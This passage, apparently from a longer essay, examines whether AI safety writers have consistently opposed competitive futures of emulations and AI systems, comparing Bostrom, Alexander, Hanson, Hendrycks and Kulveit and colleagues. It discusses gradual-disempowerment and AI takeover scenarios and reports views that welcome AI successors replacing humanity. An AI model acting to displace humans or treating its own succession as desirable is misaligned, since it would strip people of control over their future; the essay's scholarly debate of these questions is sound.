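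Kulveit and colleagues draw on this tradition too, especially where they discuss culture. They cite Dawkins, along with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who studied how customs and beliefs evolve. They don't cite Lewontin and don't need his conditions, because much of their argument is about incentives.

### Assadi's general definition

Assadi, writing later, groups Alexander, Bostrom, Hanson, and Critch and Krueger together as some of the few writers who have discussed evolutionary futures at length. This grouping does not show that they learned from each other.

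His definition covers any future that competition produced and that almost nobody who held power beforehand would have chosen. It is useful because it doesn't depend on uploads, AI or a view about which future would be bad. Competition that people set up on purpose doesn't count, so shops can compete for customers in a future that humanity has chosen. A compromise doesn't count merely because it leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied.

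Assadi derives a minimum probability for such a future from the three safeguards he considers. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If someone puts these three probabilities at 60, 70 and 80 percent, the minimum is their product, about 34 percent. A 20 percent chance that humanity dies out or that uncontrolled AI seizes power first would lower it to about 27 percent. Getting the minimum below 1 percent without that adjustment would require putting each of the three at about 20 percent, which means being fairly sure that each safeguard would appear if the ones before it failed. The formula doesn't determine the right numbers, but it makes the whole subject harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

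A future that nobody chose may not be bad. Assadi thinks early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, who probably wouldn't have chosen farming if asked. Yet most people alive today wouldn't exist without it. One reader of Sotala's essay similarly suggested that whatever humanity evolves into might be "way cooler" from its own point of view. That is weak comfort, because selection would have shaped that point of view too. But it shows why writers who warn against competition have to say exactly what would be lost.

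### Four accounts compared

The four main accounts give different answers to that question.

| Account | Who competes | What does the selecting | What people lose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2004) | Uploads, and modules taken from their minds | Economic productivity and speed of copying | Consciousness, or activities worth having for their own sake | A singleton that taxes some kinds of mind and subsidises others |
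| Alexander (2014) | Anyone with rivals, from fish farmers to emulations | The advantage of giving up a value that others keep | Whatever competitors can give up, including art, love and perhaps consciousness | A superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values |
| Hendrycks (2023) | AI systems, and the companies and armies that use them | Human choices under competitive pressure, and later the AI systems' own choices | Control of the future, and perhaps survival | Safety research, regulation, international cooperation and an AI Leviathan |
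| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Firms, states and cultural ideas | Markets, rivalry between states, and what AI systems pass on | Influence over the economy, culture and government | Monitoring, limits on AI, stronger democracy and research on aligning whole societies |

Bostrom and Alexander both want one supreme power to end the competition. The later papers instead recommend rules, institutions and agreements among many parties, although such an agreement could count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. The larger difference is that Bostrom fears the loss of conscious, worthwhile lives, whether they run on neurons or silicon, while the later papers mainly warn of danger to human beings and their control over events.

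### A world of happy replacements

A hypothetical case shows how these fears differ. Suppose that over two centuries AI systems gradually take over all the work and come to own 99 percent of all wealth. They are conscious, fond of one another, and spend much of their time on music and philosophy. They kill nobody and steal nothing. The remaining humans live comfortably on the other 1 percent but have no say in how the world is run.

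Bostrom could hardly call this the catastrophe he had in mind. He wanted eudaemonic agents to hold as many resources as possible, and in this world they hold everything, as they did at the start, when all of them were human. If the AI systems can support more good lives with the same resources, he might consider the change an improvement. He would have grounds to object if the AI systems had cheated people, but they haven't.

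Alexander's position is harder to classify. He would accept rulers who merely get along with humans, and these AI systems seem to get along with the people who are left. He also imagined nonhuman minds appearing in a dead economy and regarded that as a rescue. He would probably be sad that people had lost influence but not think that everything of value was gone.

People in this world have become what Hendrycks calls a "displaced, second-class species", the outcome his paper is meant to prevent. His example of an AI system that replaces people with digital minds to increase pleasure is close to this case. He adds that even AI systems that scrupulously avoided lying and killing might leave people without good lives in a world designed for AI.

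He doesn't explain why the world would be worse overall if happier minds took people's place. He says such an AI could be disastrous "for humanity", which leaves that question open. In his answer to Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI scientist who accepts that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", he calls such views deeply alarming. But his main arguments, that evolution might produce AI systems locked in conflict and that haste is dangerous, don't apply to a world where the transition has already gone well for the AI systems. His remaining reason is loyalty to human beings, which he expects his readers to share. Many of them surely do, but Bostrom gives a different reason.

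Kulveit and colleagues would also count this world as a disaster. They say that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. They judge the outcome by how much influence people have, regardless of how happy the new owners are, and people's share of the world's wealth has dropped from all of it to 1 percent.

They picture such a future less cheerfully, however, with an economy that builds huge computing centres for calculations that no person understands and that serve no human purpose. Bostrom would object as strongly as they do if nobody enjoyed any of it. The two views differ only if the AI systems lead good lives, and no one yet knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

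That uncertainty offers a way to narrow the gap. Someone could agree with Bostrom that good lives matter wherever they occur, and still want people to stay in control because we can only be confident that people have such lives. Control would then be a precaution that could end once the evidence about AI consciousness was good enough. Hendrycks's view is partly compatible with this, since he thinks people might one day share society fairly with AI systems. But a temporary precaution doesn't fit everything in the later writing. Duvenaud offered his story of the family losing its land to digital minds as an example of how people might be dispossessed, not as a decision that better evidence would justify.

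The two views also differ on a world where people never lose control. Suppose citizens keep every vote and own every company, but gradually edit their own minds until they want nothing except to work. Sotala described how this could happen with pleasure, as each small change someone makes to feel better makes the next easier to accept. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment without considering whether a society is ethical or just, so by their definition this society is very well aligned, because its citizens get what they want. Bostrom would classify it as the scenario he calls All-Work-And-No-Fun.

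## What the continuity shows about consistent opposition

The defence of AI safety writers relies on an inference from their record of warnings. It has three premises:

- Early writers opposed worlds where brain emulations compete without restraint.
- Later writers oppose worlds where AI systems compete without restraint.
- The later writers continue the work of the earlier ones.

The conclusion is the consistent-opposition claim, that AI safety writers as a group have long wanted to prevent such worlds.

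The premise about later writers is true of Hendrycks and of Kulveit and colleagues. The premise about early writers is true of Bostrom and Alexander but not of Hanson, who recommended accepting the emulation economy, and in 2013 Christiano expected competition to turn out fairly well. The premise about continuity is true of Kulveit and colleagues, who drew on the emulation literature, but probably not of Hendrycks, who seems to have taken his argument from evolutionary biology.

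Even without these exceptions, the premises would cover only a few people. If a grandmother, her son and her granddaughter all vote against a new dam, their votes show that one family has long opposed it, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the town.

### Copied warnings and independent ones

If the later writers copied the earlier ones, their texts show that the worry has lasted but add little independent support for it. Writers who reached the same view separately would be evidence of wider agreement, but not of a continuous tradition.

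Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the claim is true, then reads four texts that warn against competition. Each text is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the four writers worked independently, the odds double four times to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If three of them copied the fourth, only the original text counts, and the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

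A copied warning should usually count as some evidence for the claim, because a writer who disagreed with the original could have ignored or attacked it. If each copy were 1.2 times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds would be about 3.5 to 1. The four main accounts are probably neither fully independent nor all copies of one original, since Hendrycks seems to have worked separately from the other three. Counting them as two independent sources gives odds of 4 to 1. Bostrom and Hendrycks both learned from Darwin, but Darwin's theory explains which variants spread, so each still had to decide whether the result was welcome.

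Copying matters to readers who use these texts to judge whether the warning is correct, or what other AI safety writers believe. Readers who only want to know what Kulveit and colleagues think can read their paper and ignore where they got the argument. Twenty people who repeat one neighbour's report of a fire may all believe it, but their agreement still rests on a single witness.

### Choosing texts because they fit

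These odds also hold only if the reader didn't pick the texts for their content. A person defending AI safety writers will naturally look for texts that contain warnings.

Suppose 50 writers have discussed these futures, and someone wants to show that they consistently oppose competitive outcomes. She could easily find four opponents to quote whether 45 of the writers are opponents or only 10, so her quotations don't help us tell which number is right. If she had instead drawn four writers at random and all four were opponents, that result would be about 710 times as likely with 45 opponents as with 10.

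Many AI safety writers have also said little about competition. Those who fear a single system with the wrong goals, as in the older accounts that Hendrycks criticises, have less reason to ask what would happen if many systems competed. Their silence is not evidence that they oppose competition or that they accept it.

A fairer test must include people who studied the same futures and did not object to them. Hanson is the most important case because he studied the emulation economy in more detail than anyone else.

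### Hanson's defence of the emulation world

Hanson thinks most emulations would have lives worth living. In *The Age of Em*, he tells readers who find near-subsistence wages frightening that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on the equivalent. In a critique, Econlib (2016) quotes this passage and asks how a middle-class American parent would feel on hearing it about her own child, which would probably make her feel worse.

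That is a good reply to the suggestion that poverty is nothing to fear. But Hanson has also said in online discussion that he understands why it would be better for poor people to be rich, though not why it would be better if they had never existed.

His readers disagree partly about how to value populations of different sizes. Suppose the available hardware could support either 1,000 emulations with a wellbeing of 10 each or 20,000 with a wellbeing of 1 each. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would prefer the larger population, because its total is 20,000 rather than 10,000, while someone who cares about the average would prefer the smaller one. If the hardware could support only 8,000 emulations with a wellbeing of 1, both would prefer the smaller population. Competition favours whatever spreads, which won't necessarily produce the largest total wellbeing.

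Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Bostrom's institute, argued with Hanson about this online. Hanson said Armstrong seemed to think most lives in history were not worth living, and suggested that Armstrong would most want to stop change so that people very much like him would continue to dominate. Armstrong answered that he would rather those past lives had been better than more numerous. He said he wanted a lot of change, towards more freedom, excitement and fun, and that to avoid a Malthusian future he would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men, white people or any copy of himself.

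Armstrong's answer is good evidence that he opposed the competition itself. He objected to a world with little individual choice, many deaths and possibly a lot of pain, and hardly cared whether its inhabitants resembled him. His answer therefore gives little reason to think he would have objected to replacement by successors who lived well.

Other participants asked Hanson whether people should work towards the emulation future or try to avoid it. He said he was mainly trying to predict what would happen with little regulation, and that his analysis could also help people who wanted a different outcome. When one pressed him to compare the emulation world with life now, he imagined trillions of emulations with lives worth living, alongside the billions of humans who would exist anyway. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. He doubted that anyone could choose between such different futures,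 although people might make an emulation world arrive slightly sooner or more smoothly.

This comparison makes the choice easier because it adds emulations without taking anything from the humans, whereas in Malthusian competition newcomers use resources that other people might have wanted. Hanson's answer shows that he would welcome a populous emulation world where humans also did well, but he might not welcome one where consciousness had disappeared or humans were left with nothing.

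He also gives a reason not to trust a first reaction of disgust. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes him comparing people who reject the emulation future to parents who want to disown a child. Foragers often despised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers have often despised industrial life. Hanson advises people to study how their descendants would live, what they would enjoy and what they would say about us before rejecting them. He "cannot confidently say" that someone who does all this and still wants to disown them is wrong.

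This is sensible advice, but the fact that people have often disapproved of their successors doesn't prove they were wrong. The descendants' own testimony would also have limits. The same post summarises Bostrom's worry that employers might select digital workers for liking a life close to slavery. If such workers said they loved their jobs, that would be good evidence that they were happy, but much weaker evidence that nothing important had been lost, because employers would have screened out anyone likely to miss it.

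In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson extends his defence from emulations to AI in general. He argues that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. He thinks anyone who feels an evolved instinct to fight them is making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts that help descendants, however strange those descendants are.

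*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about the evolution of ideas, objects that AI systems trained on human writing inherit people's ideas but not their genes, a distinction this passage overlooks. Parental instincts evolved because they helped children who carried the parents' genes. By Hamilton's rule, a person has no more reason to make sacrifices for an AI system than for a stranger's pet. In any case, Hanson's appeal to natural selection can't settle whether people should welcome AI systems, because, as Bostrom pointed out, a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter.

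Hanson has a better argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He argues that even without AI, later generations would eventually have values that people today would consider "unaligned", and some of those generations might be alive at the same time as us and more powerful than we are. A sudden takeover by one AI system, he says, would differ mainly in that its "descendants" would be made of metal and mathematics, the change would be much faster, and the system would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the material can matter so much and finds the speed implausible.

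He is probably right that some people fear AI for reasons that apply to any distant future. But speed and property matter a lot to people alive at the time. If values change over several centuries, parents can teach their children and argue with them, and old people can keep their homes, but neither may be possible if values change in a year. Someone could therefore accept that her great-grandchildren will have strange values and still want to prevent a fast transition to AI.

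### Whether Hanson counts as an AI safety writer

A defender of the consistent-opposition claim could argue that Hanson isn't an exception because he isn't an AI safety writer. She would need a criterion for who counts as one that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of competition. If she excludes him only because he doesn't mind the emulation world, she makes the claim true by definition.

Hanson has close professional links to the field. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* requests $264,525 over three years for him to study a future in which AI develops gradually from ordinary software and no single actor dominates. It names Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, as the sponsor. In the attached proposal, addressed to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, Hanson argues that people who want to reduce AI risk need to know more about how AI will develop. The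 application also lists his research associate position at Bostrom's institute and the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, published by Yudkowsky's organisation.

But Hanson hasn't treated AI safety as urgent. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and resources spent on it now couldn't be used for anything else.

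If the defender counts only people who work mainly on making AI safer, she can leave out Hanson, but she also has to leave out Alexander, who blogs about many subjects. Bostrom's 2004 paper is about human evolution and discusses AI only briefly, so she would lose most of her early evidence. If she counts anyone who has contributed substantially to debates about advanced AI, she can keep Bostrom and Alexander, but she has to include Hanson too and admit that the early writers disagreed.

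### People who accept or welcome AI successors

Matthew Barnett is a more recent case. He worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He has argued for letting AI systems own property and make contracts, partly because this would give them peaceful ways to pursue their goals. Hendrycks, by contrast, says people should avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades.

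Barnett's argument is partly about safety, since an AI system with something to lose has less reason to fight. But he accepts a future where AI systems hold their own wealth, which is how Duvenaud expects people to lose their influence. Someone could share Barnett's wish to avoid violence and still consider the likely outcome a disaster. His views suggest that people close to the field disagree about replacement, even when they agree that a war between humans and AI would be terrible.

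Other people openly discuss succession as a goal. The podcast The Trajectory has a series, "Worthy Successor", about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future beyond humanity. Hanson, the guest on its sixteenth instalment, warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the current world order. Bostrom feared that selection would be too strong, and Hanson now seems to fear that our civilisation can't survive selection.

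Hendrycks responds to three well-known people who welcome AI successors. The first is Larry Page, one of Google's founders. In the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate between Page and Elon Musk, Page believed that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds beauty in belonging to a process that makes the universe more complex. Richard Sutton, another AI researcher, expects the arrival of superhuman AI to be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad".

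Hendrycks replies that many such thinkers confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which makes them obese when food is plentiful. It also reinforced racist and xenophobic tendencies, because people favour their own kin. These examples are good evidence against trusting evolution to produce good results. But they don't show that digital minds would live badly, since careful designers could make happy minds without leaving anything to evolution.

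Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton are technologists, not AI safety writers, so they are not exceptions to the claim. They are still a useful comparison. Page and Bostrom could agree that a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon, but Page expects a good future if people leave digital minds alone, whereas Bostrom fears that competition could then destroy everything of value. Hendrycks also disagrees with Page about replacement, so he is better evidence for the claim than Bostrom.

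### Carlsmith on controlling the future

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written at length about the danger of AI systems that seek power, but he is also uneasy about the wish to control the future. He uses the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and intelligence, which he finds in Yudkowsky's account of AI risk. If evolution doesn't favour what is good, and clever minds don't discover it on their own, people may conclude that someone with the right values has to steer everything.

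Carlsmith points out that this gives humans the same ambition they fear in AI, extreme control over the universe. He thinks people should take the traditional suspicion of such ambitions seriously, and he examines Hanson's criticism of AI safety with that suspicion in mind. His worry clearly applies to Alexander's "Gardener", a single superintelligence that would permanently suppress all competition.

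This doesn't make Carlsmith a supporter of unrestrained competition, since someone can object to the damage competition does and still not want one party to control everything. His position is not a counterexample to the consistent-opposition claim, but it shows that AI safety writers have no agreed remedy. If the only alternative to competition were permanent control by one power, some of them might reluctantly prefer a certain amount of competition.

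### Would a managed digital future answer the critics?

Critics such as Torres can accept all of these warnings and reply that the same writers would be happy with a well-managed digital civilisation. In Bostrom's case, the evidence supports the critics' reply. His 2004 paper considers how uploads could change themselves safely. An upload might first make a copy of herself with the authority to reverse the change if things went wrong. He also thought that banning such changes altogether would be undesirable. His remedy is meant to let digital minds develop without losing what makes their lives good.

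He didn't later abandon this view. According to *Superintelligence 18*, his 2014 book suggests that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, their wellbeing might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". One reason for such claims is that people could mass-produce these minds, and their combined benefits could be vast. They warn that ignoring such minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They want people to plan which digital minds to create before creating them.

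The reading group's discussion contains a small example of the same attitude. Two readers discussed how to govern a society of copies, and neither objected to such a society in itself. One proposed that the law treat an emulation and all its copies as a single family, with one vote and one share of a basic income. A family that made too many copies would have less for each member but wouldn't make other families poorer. The other reader replied that only a monopoly of force could guarantee this arrangement, which would bring back the singleton.

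The critics' reply is much weaker against the later writers, who object to outcomes that good management of digital minds wouldn't prevent. Hendrycks wants to prevent people from becoming a second-class species, and Kulveit and colleagues would consider a peaceful loss of human influence a disaster even if people lived well. But Hendrycks also thinks people might one day share society fairly with AI systems, so he doesn't oppose every digital future.

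The critics could respond that this concern came late, and that Bostrom has influenced the field more than Hendrycks has. The first point is fair and counts against consistency over time. The second would need evidence about what AI safety researchers generally believe, which a few prominent texts can't provide.

### Can someone oppose a race and run in it?

The critics can also point out that some people who warn about competition work for competing companies. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives the critics some support. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause, and in September its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

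The idea of a multipolar trap offers a partial answer. A fish farmer who disconnects her filter may sincerely want a court to fine everyone who does so. Her behaviour shows that she won't bear the cost alone, not that she likes a dirty lake. But people could use this explanation to excuse almost anything, so it needs a test. A farmer who demands a fine and then votes against it probably didn't mean what she said. One who accepts inspections before her neighbours do gives better evidence of sincerity, although accepting cheap inspections is weaker evidence than running an expensive filter.

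Alexander's remedy makes the problem worse. If only a superintelligence with good values can end competition, people who trust their own values have a reason to build it first. Several groups could sincerely reason this way, and together they would create the race they wanted to avoid.

Hendrycks's remedy, close cooperation among companies and countries, doesn't give people this reason. He also argues that "nothing can be done both hastily and prudently". A company that raced while quoting him would be acting against his advice, so its conduct would be poor evidence of what he wants. It would be better evidence of whether companies that share his fears will act on them.

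### Competition, replacement and digital minds

The record best supports the claim of consistent opposition if "opposition" means opposition to uncontrolled competition. Bostrom, Alexander, Armstrong, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues all warn against it, and not all of them got the idea from the same source. Hanson is a serious exception, and Christiano's early optimism makes the record less uniform. It is reasonable to say that most prominent writers who examined competitive futures considered them dangerous, though a random sample of AI safety writers might give a different proportion. "Consistently" is too strong unless it allows for a long-running minority who disagreed.

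The record doesn't support the claim that AI safety writers have consistently opposed the replacement of humanity. Bostrom explicitly said in 2004 that replacement by machines was not what would make his unconscious society worthless, and Armstrong's objection to the Malthusian future didn't depend on replacement either. Alexander would have accepted rulers who merely got along with humans. Clear opposition to humanity losing its place, even in a peaceful and prosperous world, comes mainly from Hendrycks in 2023 and Kulveit and colleagues in 2025. Their warnings are a good answer to a critic who says that no AI safety writer cares about this, but they can't show that the field always did.

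Almost nothing supports the claim that AI safety writers oppose digital minds as such. Hendrycks comes closest to opposing them when he advises against building AI systems that can suffer or that deserve rights, but he doesn't present this as a permanent rule. Bostrom and Shulman had already started to work out what humans and digital minds would owe each other.
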